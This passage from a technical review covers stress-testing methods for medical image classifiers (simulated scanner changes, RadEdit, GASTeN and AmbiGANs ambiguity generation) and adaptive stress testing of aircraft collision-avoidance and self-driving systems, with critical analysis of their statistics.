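| Chest X-ray, recorded sex | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 83% |
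| Chest X-ray, both | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.43 | 100% |
| Breast X-ray, scanner | 0.69 | Lower | 0.53 | Lower | 96% |

For chest X-rays, changing from one manufacturer to another lowered the classifiers' average precision, a measure of the area under the precision-recall curve, and the opposite change raised it. The generated images reproduced both effects, whereas the simple image changes underestimated the loss and did not reproduce the gain. For the loss, the mean absolute error was 0.017 with generated images and at least 0.041 with simple image changes. For the gain, the error with generated images was 0.032, about the same as with blurred images (0.031).

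The results were weaker for breast images. On one scanner, the Senograph 2000D, the mean absolute error in AUC was 0.031 with generated images and between 0.033 and 0.040 with simple changes. Since the simple changes had hardly moved the AUC, the real loss was probably about 0.04, and the generated images reproduced perhaps a quarter of it. On a second scanner, the generated images were slightly less accurate than the simple changes. They were clearly better only on the third, the Clearview CSm, with an error of 0.003 against at least 0.013.

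The underestimate may have occurred because the latent variables still carried some of the original scanner's look, so replacing the scanner's name changed the images too little. Whatever the cause, a hospital should not treat a small simulated loss as evidence that the real loss will be small.

### Reasons to doubt the correlation

The 18 results for chest scanners come from only two changes of scanner, one in each direction. Classifiers tested on the same patients are affected by the same chance variation in cases, and the real test sets contained only 121 and 153 cases of pneumonia. Stammel and colleagues acknowledge that the results are not independent and give no significance tests. Random guesses about whether precision would rise or fall would be right for both scanner changes one time in four. For breast images, accuracy fell on the new scanners, so always predicting a fall would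 have been right about the direction about as often.

The value of τ suggests that the high r could come almost entirely from the difference between the two directions. Eighteen classifiers form 153 pairs, of which 81 compare classifiers from different directions. If the simulation ordered all 81 correctly and ordered the other 72 at random, τ would average 81/153, or 0.53. The actual value was 0.49. The simulation may therefore give little information about which of the nine classifiers from one direction would cope best with a given scanner, and a hospital choosing between models needs stronger evidence. When scanner and sex changed together, the same calculation for four groups gives 0.77, only slightly below the actual 0.83.

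The assumed causal graph may also be wrong. Suppose a hospital uses one scanner in the emergency department, where the sickest patients go. A generator given only the scanner's name may learn that this scanner's images contain more signs of disease, and add those signs when imitating it. Something similar could have happened here, since about 6% of the held-out images from one manufacturer showed pneumonia, compared with 2% from the other, and the generator received no pneumonia labels. Matching the test sets afterwards does not remove an association the generator has already learned. Changing recorded sex raises the same problem, because staff may have positioned men and women differently.

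If the generator adds or removes disease, the original diagnosis no longer matches the image, and a correct prediction counts as an error. Researchers usually apply three checks. Composition tests whether the generator returns the original image when no change is requested. Reversibility tests whether changing the scanner and then changing it back also returns the original image. Effectiveness tests whether a separate classifier recognises the new attribute and finds the others unchanged.

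Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) applied these checks to several generators in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*. One was a hierarchical autoencoder, the type that Stammel and colleagues used. After it changed the patient's sex, the separate classifier recognised the new sex in 98% of images but matched the original label for fluid around the lungs in only 67%. The fluid label was kept in 81% of images with their own generator, RadCF, and in 89% with another generator. These figures make it unsafe to assume that the disease survives, but they don't measure the error in the pneumonia experiment, because the classifier also makes mistakes and the images came from a different collection. Stammel and colleagues left a review by radiologists to future work.

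All three checks can also miss a realistic but wrong image, because nobody has an X-ray of the same patient at the same moment from the other scanner to compare it with. Stanley, Vigneshwaran and colleagues (2025) therefore built artificial datasets in which the correct counterfactual is known, described in *Synthetic Ground Truth Counterfactuals for Comprehensive Evaluation of Causal Generative Models*.

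Generated images can be useful even when they don't predict how much performance a model will lose. Xing and colleagues trained ten models to detect fluid around the lungs, making the direction of the X-ray beam an increasingly strong clue to the answer. Such a clue can arise in practice because very ill patients often can't stand, so staff X-ray them lying down and from the front. When they changed only the beam direction in the generated images, 11% of predictions flipped with no such clue in training, and 47% with the strongest. The models' AUCs on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84, so the problem didn't show in them. The 11% is a useful baseline, since some flips will come from the generator's errors.

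### A scanner with few images or none

The generators in the main experiments were trained on images from the target scanners. Stammel and colleagues kept the test patients and all diagnoses out of this training, but they needed many images labeled with the scanner's name. With this method, researchers don't have to diagnose patients from the new scanner or match them to patients from the old ones. However, the method can't imitate a scanner whose images were not in the training data, even if the decoder is given that scanner's name.

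A small collection may be enough to adapt an existing generator. Xing and colleagues adapted a generator trained on CheXpert to X-rays from NIH-14, another American collection, which has more than 100,000 images. When adapted with 5% of the new training images, which is still several thousand, the generator changed the view successfully in 99% of cases, compared with 68% for a generator trained from scratch on the same images.

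For a scanner that nobody has images from, a tester can only apply simple image changes at a range of severities and look for sudden failures, and passing would be weak evidence that the model is reliable on that scanner. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) shows how much accuracy can differ between machines. The study ran a commercial AI system on 22,673 breast X-rays from a Swiss screening programme, using one alert threshold throughout. The system caught 90.5% of cancers on Siemens machines, 90.5% on GE machines and 65.7% on Philips machines. According to an executive of the company that makes it, most of its training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines.

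The Philips group had only 35 cancers, so the 95% interval for its sensitivity is wide, from 48% to 81%. The scores clearly differed, however, with a median of 3 out of 100 on Philips machines, 10 on Siemens and 8 on GE. Lowering the Philips threshold from 23 to 16 let the AI system catch 27 of the 35 cancers (77%) instead of 23. Blum and colleagues still considered its performance on Philips machines poor, and suggested that some devices may be unsuitable for the system even with a threshold set for them.

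A clinic can correct a shift in a model's scores without knowing any diagnoses. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, match scores from a new scanner to those from the old one by rank, so that a score at the 90th percentile on the new scanner is replaced by the 90th percentile score on the old one. On one unfamiliar scanner, this raised sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 from 0.295 to 0.651. Images of about 250 women from the new scanner were enough to make the correction.

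The correction assumes that both machines see a similar mix of patients. If the new clinic has twice as many cancers, matching the distributions lowers some of the high scores and hides the difference. The correction also can't restore information that the new scanner fails to record. Still, judging by the experiment, the first few hundred real images seem more valuable than any simulation. Roschewitz and colleagues found that AUC stayed about the same on new scanners, but the balance between missed cancers and false alarms changed. Stammel and colleagues measured only AUC and average precision, so a test with generated images should also measure errors at the clinic's own threshold.

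### Editing one region with RadEdit

A scanner affects the whole image, but some of a model's weaknesses depend on a single object or patch of disease. *RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) changes such a region according to a written instruction. It uses a diffusion model trained on 487,680 chest X-rays, which learns to turn random noise into images by removing the noise in small steps.

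For example, a model that relies on chest drains to detect collapsed lungs can raise a false alarm for a patient whose lung has recovered but who still has the drain. To create such patients, RadEdit works like this:

1. Mark the collapsed lung as the region to edit and the drain as the region to keep. Enter "No acute cardiopulmonary process", a radiologist's phrase for a normal chest X-ray.
2. Add noise to the original image in stages and store the details needed to reconstruct it.
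3. Remove the noise in stages. At each stage the model makes one estimate of the noise with the text, ε_text, and one without, ε₀. Inside the region to edit, use ε₀ + w(ε_text − ε₀), where w is 15, which pushes the result strongly towards the text. Elsewhere use ε₀, so that the surroundings can adjust and leave no visible edge.
4. After each stage, restore the original contents of the region to keep.
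5. Discard the result if a separate model finds that the image has not changed in the way the text describes.

The region to keep is necessary because drains and collapsed lungs usually appear together in the training images. A text-only method removed the drain along with the collapsed lung.

They also tested a COVID-19 detector whose positive and negative examples came from different hospitals. They erased the signs of COVID-19 but left the rest of the image, including the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. In both experiments, they compared a classifier trained on the misleading data with one trained to avoid the problem.

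| Task and classifier | Accuracy on ordinary test images | Accuracy on edited images |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, misleading training data | 99.1% | 5.5% |
| COVID-19, positives and negatives from the same source | 74.4% | 76.0% |
| Collapsed lung, misleading training data | 93.3% | 17.9% |
| Collapsed lung, also trained to outline drains and collapsed lungs | 93.7% | 81.7% |

The second classifier in each pair helps check whether strange marks left by the generator caused the errors. If they had, the second classifier should have failed as well. This check is persuasive for failures this large, although a better-trained classifier might also be less sensitive to such marks. The edited sets contain only patients without the disease, so they can measure only false alarms.

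The ordinary test set had 16 real patients with a drain and no collapsed lung, compared with more than 600 edited images. Testing the classifier on those 16 would still be a useful check for a fault this large. If it were right about three of them, the 95% interval for its accuracy would be 7% to 43%, far below the 93.3% on ordinary images. Earlier research on real X-rays found the same weakness, which supports the direction of the result but not the exact figure of 17.9%.

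RadEdit can also test models that outline organs, because the correct outline stays the same if the edit does not move the organ's edge. Pérez-García and colleagues added pacemakers to X-rays of mostly healthy people and measured the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by the model's outline and the correct one, divided by the sum of their areas. The score of a model trained mainly on healthy lungs fell from 97.4% to 85.0%. The score of a model trained on patients with many conditions fell less, from 95.5% to 87.3%.

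The edits don't always work. When Xing and colleagues used RadEdit to add or remove fluid around the lungs in 1,000 X-rays, their checking classifier detected the intended change in only 57%, though it found the patient's sex and the view unchanged in at least 97%. The tester also has to suspect the weakness first and have someone mark the regions, while the scanner method needs only the scanner's name. Some conditions still can't be tested this way, such as an enlarged heart, which changes the visible outline of the lungs, so the tester would need a new correct outline before scoring the model.

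## Generating ambiguous images near a classifier's decision boundary

A tester who makes a counterfactual image or erases a patch of disease has to decide what to change, which usually requires suspecting a weakness. A tester who doesn't suspect one can train a generator to produce images near the classifier's decision boundary. A two-class classifier C gives each image x a score C(x) between 0 and 1, and the boundary is where the predicted class changes, usually at C(x) = 0.5. Few real images lie near the boundary of an accurate classifier, so the tester has to generate more.

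### How GASTeN works

The method that Cunha and colleagues introduced in *GASTeN* uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z into an image G(z). The discriminator D estimates the probability that an image is real. Training adjusts D to maximise

E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))],

where x is a real image. It also adjusts G so that D rates the generated images as real, for which the usual loss is L_GAN = −E[log D(G(z))]. GASTeN adds the classifier under test:

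1. Train the GAN on real images of the two classes, without the classifier, until it makes recognisable images.
2. Feed the generated images to the classifier as well, keeping the classifier's internal numbers fixed.
3. Continue training the generator with the loss L_GAN + α × |C(G(z)) − 0.5|, averaged over the generated images.
4. Generate many images and keep those with scores between 0.4 and 0.6.

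The second term in step 3 is the confusion distance, and α sets its weight. If α is too small, most images remain easy to classify. If it is too large, the generator may produce noise that happens to score 0.5, or only a few distinct images (mode collapse). Step 3 also needs the classifier's gradients, which a hospital testing a vendor's product may not have. *Enhancing the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Boundary Conditional GAN* (2019) had already used a similar penalty to generate images near a decision boundary, but used them as extra training data to protect the classifier against adversarial attacks.

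One of the two numbers researchers use to judge the generated images is the average confusion distance, the mean of |C(x) − 0.5|, where C(x) is the classifier's score for image x. For three images with scores of 0.45, 0.52 and 0.60, it is (0.05 + 0.02 + 0.10)/3 = 0.057. Its maximum is 0.5, which means the classifier was certain about every image. An average of 0.25 could mean that every image scores 0.25 or 0.75, or that half score exactly 0.5 and the rest score 0 or 1, so a tester should also count the images that score between 0.4 and 0.6.

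The Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures realism. A network trained on everyday photographs converts the real and generated images into lists of features, and the FID compares the means μ and covariance matrices Σ of the two sets:

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_rΣ_g)^½).

With only one feature, the FID is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If the real images have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the generated ones have 3 and 1.5, the FID is 1² + 0.5² = 1.25. A lower FID is usually better, but a set of ambiguous images should differ from a set of mostly clear ones, so some increase in FID is a sign of success.

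### The Gaussian loss in GASTeNv2

GASTeN often produced few images near the boundary. Teixeira, Gomes and colleagues (2024), in *GASTeNv2*, made two changes. They restored two convolutional layers that the original had replaced with simpler linear ones, and they replaced the confusion distance in the loss with

½ log σ² + (C(G(z)) − 0.5)²/(2σ²).

This Gaussian loss is the negative logarithm of a bell curve centred on 0.5 with variance σ², leaving out a constant. The tester fixes σ² in advance, so the first term never changes and doesn't affect training. The remaining term is the squared distance from 0.5, weighted by α/(2σ²), so halving the variance has the same effect as doubling α.

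With α = 30, the penalty in the original loss changes at a constant rate of 30, whatever the score. For the Gaussian loss with α = 1 and σ² = 0.005, the rate is 200 times the score's distance from 0.5, which gives 80 for a score of 0.9 and 10 for a score of 0.55. The Gaussian loss therefore pushes images less as they get closer to the boundary, and its variance controls how much deviation from 0.5 it tolerates.

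It doesn't set the actual spread of the scores, though. A bell curve with a variance of 0.005 would have 84% of its values between 0.4 and 0.6, but only about 51% of the images in the experiment below fell in that range.

The researchers tested the changes on small classifiers that distinguish handwritten digits. The table shows the results for distinguishing 5s from 3s with the largest classifier, which classified 96.3% of real digits correctly. For each version, they chose the settings that gave the lowest average confusion distance.

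| Version | Average confusion distance | FID | Images scoring 0.4 to 0.6, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GASTeN | 0.331 | 13.46 | 1,579 |
| New layers, original loss | 0.127 | 26.69 | 4,595 |
| New layers, Gaussian loss | 0.110 | 34.63 | 5,074 |

Together, the two changes cut the distance by two-thirds and more than doubled the FID. The new layers account for over 90% of the reduction in distance. The Gaussian loss brought the images only slightly closer to the boundary and raised the FID by another 8 points. Teixeira and colleagues acknowledge that this loss did not clearly outperform the original and prefer it mainly because its variance is adjustable.

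A tester who can easily generate more images may not need either change. For the smallest classifier, 2,620 of 10,000 images from the original GASTeN received a classifier output between 0.4 and 0.6, and those images had an FID of 9.21. The version with new layers produced 6,756 such images, with an FID of 20.10. Generating 26,000 images with the original and discarding those outside that range would leave about as many ambiguous images, and they would be more realistic. On another pair of digits, 7 and 1, two of the original version's 18 runs suffered mode collapse, but a tester can see that by looking at the images and retrain.

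Filtering doesn't always work so well. Gomes, Teixeira and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Patterns in Ambiguity*, used the original GASTeN with 15 combinations of classifier and dataset. Keeping only images near the boundary discarded 86% of them on average and raised the FID by 250 points. For their smallest classifier for 5 and 3, the images were realistic overall but unrealistic near the boundary, the opposite of the result above. This may be because they used different settings and trained the generator for fewer passes through the data. Small samples may also have contributed, since *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score* (2020) shows that FID is biased in finite samples and that comparing equal numbers of images doesn't fix this. A tester should therefore measure the FID of the images that remain after filtering and look at a sample of them.

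### Finding out what the images have in common

Thousands of ambiguous images are of little use without a summary, so Gomes and colleagues clustered them by the classifier's embeddings, as the slice discovery method GEORGE does with real cases, and picked the most central image of each cluster as its prototype.

For a classifier of 7s and 1s, every prototype was missing part of the top of the 7. A map of how each pixel affected the score also showed that the top corner and middle line of the digit counted towards 7. The researchers concluded that the classifier has difficulty learning this feature. But a 7 without its top looks like a 1 to people as well, so low confidence may be the correct response. To check whether the classifier is at fault, a tester could erase the top of real 7s a little at a time and record when the classifier's score starts to fall and when people change their answer.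 If the score starts to fall long before people change their answer, the classifier depends too heavily on the top stroke.

This example came from the combination with the best-separated groups. The 15 combinations scored between 0.26 and 0.52 for separation, on a scale from −1 to 1, so some groups overlapped.

Developers can add the prototypes to a model card, a document that describes a model's uses and limits. They can also label the images and use them for retraining, or check that a model designed to withhold predictions on uncertain cases does so for these. In a clinic, staff could use a prototype to help decide which cases to send to a specialist.

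The decision boundary used to generate images should match the hospital's threshold. If the hospital sends an alert at a score of 0.22, images that score 0.5 are well inside the region that triggers alerts, so testing with them reveals little about the patients whose treatment depends on a small change in score. The tester can centre the Gaussian loss at 0.22 instead of 0.5.

### Measuring overconfidence with AmbiGANs

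GASTeN finds images that are ambiguous for one classifier. Comparing several classifiers on the same images requires images that are ambiguous in general. In *Hubris Benchmarking with AmbiGANs*, Teixeira, Gomes and colleagues (2025) tried to make such images by training 50 classifiers with varied designs on separate parts of the data. They trained their generator with the GASTeNv2 loss, replacing C(G(z)) with the average score of the 50 classifiers.

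The researchers call an image universally ambiguous if every classifier gives it a score of 0.5, but the loss constrains only their average. If 25 classifiers score an image 0.02 and 25 score it 0.98, the average is 0.5 and the penalty is as low as it can be, although every classifier is almost certain. Penalising each classifier's own squared distance would close this gap, because

(1/50) Σₖ (Cₖ − 0.5)² = (C̄ − 0.5)² + Var(Cₖ),

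where C̄ is the average score. The extra term is the disagreement between classifiers. With the existing images, a tester can compute that variance and discard those on which it is high.

The group generated sets of 5,000 images for each of three tasks: telling the digit 9 from 8, dresses from T-shirts, and pneumonia from normal chest X-rays. They then tested ConvNext, a convolutional network, and ViT, a vision transformer, both trained on large image collections and adapted to each task. The hubris score runs from 0, for no overconfidence, towards 1.

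| Task | Accuracy on real images: ConvNext | Accuracy: ViT | Average confusion distance: ConvNext | Distance: ViT | Hubris: ConvNext | Hubris: ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 99.95% | 99.07% | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Clothing | 98.30% | 93.97% | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Chest X-rays | 95.38% | 90.63% | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.97 | 0.92 |

ConvNext was more accurate than ViT in every task, but also more confident about the ambiguous images. On the generated X-rays, its scores were on average 0.01 away from complete certainty, compared with 0.09 for ViT. Teixeira and colleagues suggest that ViT may be more reliable where ambiguity matters, for example in diagnosis, but a doctor would still get little warning from either network that an X-ray was ambiguous.

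The hubris score alone is a poor basis for choosing ViT. A classifier that gives 0.51 to every image of one class and 0.49 to every image of the other is always right and has almost no hubris, but its scores are no different for clear cases than for doubtful ones. ViT's lower hubris may be partly due to lower confidence on all images, and the comparison includes only accuracy for real images, not confidence. A tester should also check each network's confidence on clear cases.

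Recalibration can change the hubris score without changing any diagnosis. One standard method divides the log-odds of every score by a constant. With a constant of 3, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.82, and the hubris score of a network that gave 0.99 to every ambiguous image would fall from 0.96 to 0.69.

### Checking the formula for hubris

The published formula is

hubris = 1 − exp(−KL(ŷ | Ref)/KL(U | Ref)),

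where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Here ŷ is the distribution of the classifier's scores and U is a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The paper defines Ref as a distribution with all its probability at exactly 0.5.

The formula doesn't work as written. Ref puts all its probability on 0.5, so KL(ŷ | Ref) is infinite if ŷ puts any probability on other values. Even a classifier with scores of 0.499 and 0.501 would have an infinite divergence. KL(U | Ref) is also infinite, so the ratio is undefined.

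Dividing the scores into bins and giving each bin a little probability under Ref makes both divergences finite, but the result is misleading. Suppose there are 11 equal bins, and Ref gives 0.99 to the middle one and 0.001 to each of the others. A classifier that scores every image 0.6 and one that scores every image 1.0 then both have a hubris of 0.83, because the divergence does not depend on how far a bin is from the centre. The result also changes with the number of bins and the small probability chosen.

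The published results fit a different calculation, which treats each score p as a pair of probabilities, (p, 1 − p), and compares it with (0.5, 0.5):

d(p) = p ln(p/0.5) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/0.5).

This is 0 when p is 0.5 and ln 2 (0.693) when p is 0 or 1. Its average over uniformly distributed scores is ln 2 − ½ (0.193), so the hubris score becomes 1 − exp(−d̄/0.193), where d̄ is the average of d(p) over the ambiguous images. The highest possible score is then 1 − exp(−0.693/0.193) = 0.972, which would explain why ConvNext never scored above 0.97. ViT's results are also consistent with this formula. On the clothing images, its average confusion distance of 0.33 allows a hubris score between 0.71 and 0.91, and the published score is 0.80.

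If this is the calculation behind the results, hubris values need careful interpretation. A classifier that gives every image a score of 0.6 has a hubris of 0.10, while a score of 0.75 gives 0.49 and a score of 0.9 gives 0.85. Completely random scores give 0.63. Most of the scale therefore covers moderate confidence, and large differences in confidence near certainty barely change the hubris. The average confusion distance can be read directly, so it is worth reporting too.

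### Low confidence and wrong answers

A well-calibrated classifier misclassifies about half of the real images it scores near 0.5, but such a score doesn't show that it got a particular image wrong. A generated image has no correct answer until somebody labels it, so the tester can't calculate an error rate before then. The number of generated images also doesn't show how often ambiguous cases occur, but the tester can estimate this by counting the real test images with scores between 0.4 and 0.6.

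A search near 0.5 also misses confident mistakes, which are often more dangerous because people rarely think to check them. *Stress Testing Models to Understand their Decisions* (Gomes, 2026) gives five examples of problem images for a classifier that distinguishes 4 from 9 with 98% accuracy.

| Problem | Classifier's score |
|---|---|
| Image between two classes | 0.51 |
| Rare style of handwriting | 0.48 |
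| Blur or noise | 0.53 |
| Image unlike any in the training data | 0.16 |
| Adversarial change too small to see | 0.82 |

GASTeN's filter would keep the first three and discard the last two. The three it keeps call for different remedies, so the tester has to sort them by cause before recommending one. More training examples could help with rare handwriting, and a sharper photograph could help with blur, but neither would settle what a digit halfway between 4 and 9 is.

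AmbiGANs partly address confident mistakes, because they can reveal a classifier that is certain about an image on which others are undecided. Moving the centre of the Gaussian loss to 1 would also produce confident answers, but most of them would probably be right, so a search for mistakes needs some independent idea of the correct answer. In *Generating Risky Samples with Conformity Constraints via Diffusion Models*, Yu, Zou and colleagues look for images on which a model may fail, whatever its confidence. In *NatADiff*, Collins et al. (2026) generate misclassified images that, as measured by FID, are closer to a model's natural errors than those from comparable methods. Their images also fool other models more often, so the errors are less likely to be specific to one network.

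### Whether people find the images ambiguous

The hubris score assumes that 0.5 is the correct score for every generated image. *Generating and detecting true ambiguity* (Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella, 2023) defines an input as truly ambiguous if more than one class has a nonzero probability of being correct. The probabilities needn't be equal. One digit in the dataset *mnist ambiguous* has a 59% probability of being a 7 and a 41% probability of being a 3, so the ideal score for 7 is 0.59. If the probabilities were 80% and 20%, a classifier that gave the ideal score would get a hubris score of 0.63, the same as one that guessed at random.

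The images may also be ambiguous only to the classifiers that guided the generator. Each of the 50 classifiers in AmbiGANs was trained on about a fiftieth of the training data. ConvNext could be confident about an X-ray because it detects a sign of pneumonia that those weaker classifiers did not. No radiologist labelled the generated X-rays, though Teixeira and colleagues list human labelling as a way to validate them. A test on digits partly answers this objection. On ambiguous 8s and 9s that other researchers had made by a different method, ConvNext again had a hubris of 0.97, and ViT had 0.92.

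The largest test with people had mixed results. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated digits near the boundaries of several classifiers, using a diffusion model to keep them realistic. In some cases they aimed for equal scores on two digits, and in others they pushed one classifier towards, for example, a 3 and another towards a 7. After excluding inattentive participants, they had 116,715 answers from 246 people on 19,943 images, or about six answers per image.

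People disagreed about more than half of the images. For nearly 80% of them, at least four-fifths of the answers were one or both of the intended digits. However, the researchers counted an image as balanced between two digits if each received at least 10% of the answers, so with six answers, a single answer for the second digit was enough to meet the threshold.

The classifiers were poor at predicting which images would divide people. For the VGG network, the rank correlation between its uncertainty and people's was only 0.08. After the researchers retrained it on some of the human answers, the correlation on other images rose to 0.74. The imprecision of measuring disagreement from six answers can't explain the original 0.08, because the retrained network predicted the same measure well. An ordinary classifier's score of 0.5 is therefore weak evidence that a person would hesitate.

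For medical images, several specialists should label each sample without seeing the classifier's score. If six out of ten diagnose pneumonia, a score near 0.6 is a more reasonable target than 0.5. This target still reflects only the specialists' opinions. A laboratory test or the course of the illness may eventually settle a real patient's diagnosis, but a generated X-ray has no patient to test or follow.

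Realism and true ambiguity can also conflict. Weiss, Gómez and Tonella (2022) warn that the images in a related dataset have truly ambiguous labels but don't usually look like real photographs. Such images may suit a tester who needs correct probabilities, but not one who wants to know what will happen in a clinic.

### Larger images and more than two classes

GASTeN and AmbiGANs handle only two classes, and the experiments used small images. The images of digits and clothes were 28 pixels wide, and the researchers shrank the chest X-rays from 640 pixels to 128, which can erase fine detail that a radiologist would need.

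Newer generators are much less limited by image size. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) compared three kinds of generator on five classification tasks, with 364 people judging the images. GANs did well on simple images such as digits. On more complex photographs, diffusion models produced up to 80% more valid images that still showed the intended class.

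Gomes, Teixeira and colleagues, in *Interpretable Generative Stress Testing*, use a diffusion model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, to generate images at the boundaries of a vision transformer that recognises many kinds of objects. At each denoising step, their method adjusts the image to bring the classifier's probabilities closer to a target B, such as 50% golden retriever and 50% Labrador. It measures the remaining distance by

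KLDB = Σₖ Bₖ ln(Bₖ/pₖ),

where pₖ is the classifier's probability for class k. If the probabilities for the two breeds are 0.48 and 0.42, the distance is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.48) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.42) = 0.11. If they are 0.10 and 0.88, it is 0.52. A boundary between three classes needs only a different target, with a third for each. Because the target comes first in this divergence, the result is finite whenever the classifier gives every target class some probability, so it avoids the fault in the hubris formula. In May 2026 a paper on the method was under review at the journal *Machine Learning*, and the researchers still listed what a decision boundary contains, whether ambiguity, noise or something else, as an open question.

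Other methods also let the tester choose the boundary. *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (2024) introduced Mimicry, which uses a GAN that separates an image's broad features from its fine detail. Mimicry mixes these to find images between two chosen classes. The study tested it on five classifiers of increasing complexity. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) uses Mimicry to study how restricting the generator's random inputs affects the search.

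*Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) presents LATTE, which may be more practical for a hospital because it doesn't need the classifier's internal numbers. LATTE represents a real image as latent variables, moves these towards examples from other classes and decodes the result. Across five datasets and ten classifiers, it exposed more faults than comparable methods, and many of its images stayed close to the originals. Starting from a real image also gives the tester a known diagnosis, although a specialist must check that it still holds for the altered image.

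*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) introduces HyNeA, which trains a small additional network for each test image to steer a diffusion model until the classifier shows a failure that the tester has specified. These failures can include confident mistakes far from the decision boundary, which GASTeN misses. HyNeA requires no matched pairs of original and altered images, which would be hard to collect in medicine. But the tester has to specify the failure first, whereas GASTeN's main advantage is that it needs no suspected failure to start from.

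## Searching a simulator for the most likely failure

An image classifier labels each image separately, so a tester can look for a single image that it gets wrong. An insulin pump or an aircraft's collision-avoidance system makes a series of decisions, each of which affects what happens next. It may fail only after a particular sequence of events, so testers run it in a simulator.

Testers can write the test sequences by hand. *Advanced Hybrid Automated Insulin Delivery System* (2025), for example, tested an insulin controller with the background insulin rate set 25% too high, then 25% too low. Handwritten tests are easy to repeat on the next version but cover only the problems their writers thought of. Random simulation covers more, but a reliable system may get through thousands of runs without failing.

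### How adaptive stress testing works

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely sequence of events that ends in failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, give the fullest account of the method, which dates from 2015. The tester supplies:

- a simulator that contains the system and its surroundings
- the disturbances that the search may control, such as sensor noise or a pilot's manoeuvres, with a model of how probable each one is
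- a definition of failure, such as two aircraft passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically
- a miss distance d, which measures how close a run came to failing.

Each run receives a total reward of

Σₜ ln p(xₜ | sₜ) + R if the run fails, or Σₜ ln p(xₜ | sₜ) − d if it doesn't,

where p(xₜ | sₜ) is the probability density of the disturbance xₜ when the simulator is in state sₜ, and R is a fixed bonus for failure. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the failing run with the highest reward is also the most likely one.

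Suppose the disturbances are independent sensor errors at four time steps, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. An error of z has a log-likelihood of −z²/2, apart from a constant. One error of 4 and three of 0 give −16/2 = −8. Four errors of 1.5 give 4 × (−2.25/2) = −4.5. If both sequences cause a failure, the second is about 33 times (e^3.5) as likely. A developer should therefore worry more about the four modest errors than the single large one.

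The bonus R for reaching a failure has to be large enough that a failing run scores higher than a safe one. A run with no errors has a log-likelihood of 0, so if it misses failure by 3 units, its total is −3. With R = 0, the failing run scores −4.5, so the search would return the safe run. With R = 10, the failing run scores 5.5, which is higher than −3.

### Finding the sequence

Lee and colleagues had the collision-avoidance system only as a compiled program, so they couldn't read its internal state or save a run halfway through. They controlled it through the simulator's random seeds instead. A seed is a number that determines what a random number generator produces, so the same sequence of seeds always reproduces the same run. Their method, a form of Monte Carlo tree search, builds a tree of these sequences:

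1. Start from the beginning and follow seeds tried earlier. At each step, choose the one with the highest Q + c√(ln N/n), where Q is the average reward that followed it, n is how often the search has tried it and N is the number of visits to that point. The second term favours seeds with few trials, and c sets its weight.
2. Occasionally try a new random seed, which starts a new branch.
3. Finish the run with random seeds.
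4. Use the run's reward to update the averages along its path. Repeat, and keep the best run found.

Another option is reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error which disturbance to choose in each situation. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, trained such a network to steer several ships towards a vessel with a collision-avoidance system. They gave the network a memory because the simulator revealed only part of its state. The trained network could also test other traffic situations and another version of the system.

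### Near-collisions between aircraft

Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS X, then under development for the US Federal Aviation Administration. The system tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. In the simulator, pilots obeyed its first instruction after five seconds and later ones after three. Otherwise, the search controlled how they flew.

The search found near-collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and 25 of 100 encounters between three. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, random simulation found none in the same computing time. The researchers started from situations likely to lead to a near-collision, and the search then looked for the worst continuation, so the 18% is not an estimate of risk. In the other 82 two-aircraft encounters, a near-collision may have been impossible, or the search may have missed it.

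In one near-collision, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during one pilot's five-second delay, so that pilot began to climb from below the other aircraft. In some three-aircraft encounters, all three received conflicting messages and followed the same climb rate, which kept them at similar heights as they converged. The developers already knew of this rare fault and were working on it.

The researchers also ran ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS, in parallel on the same seeds and searched for sequences in which only one failed. Out of 2,700 starting situations for each search, 10 led to a near-collision only with ACAS X and 22 only with TCAS. A hospital or manufacturer could use the same design to look for failures that an update introduced.

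### A self-driving truck and a surgical robot

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tests the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In the simulation, a vehicle cuts in front of the truck while noise distorts the truck's estimate of its position. There were no collisions in 2,000 random runs, so the 95% upper bound on the collision rate is about 0.15%. After 1,000 training runs, adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs.

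Its collisions tended to follow a single pattern and were not the most likely ones. Their average log-likelihood was −2,870, compared with −1,491 for collisions from a diffusion model that the researchers had repeatedly retrained on the most dangerous noise sequences. The diffusion model's collisions were also more varied, but only nine of its 300 runs ended in a collision.

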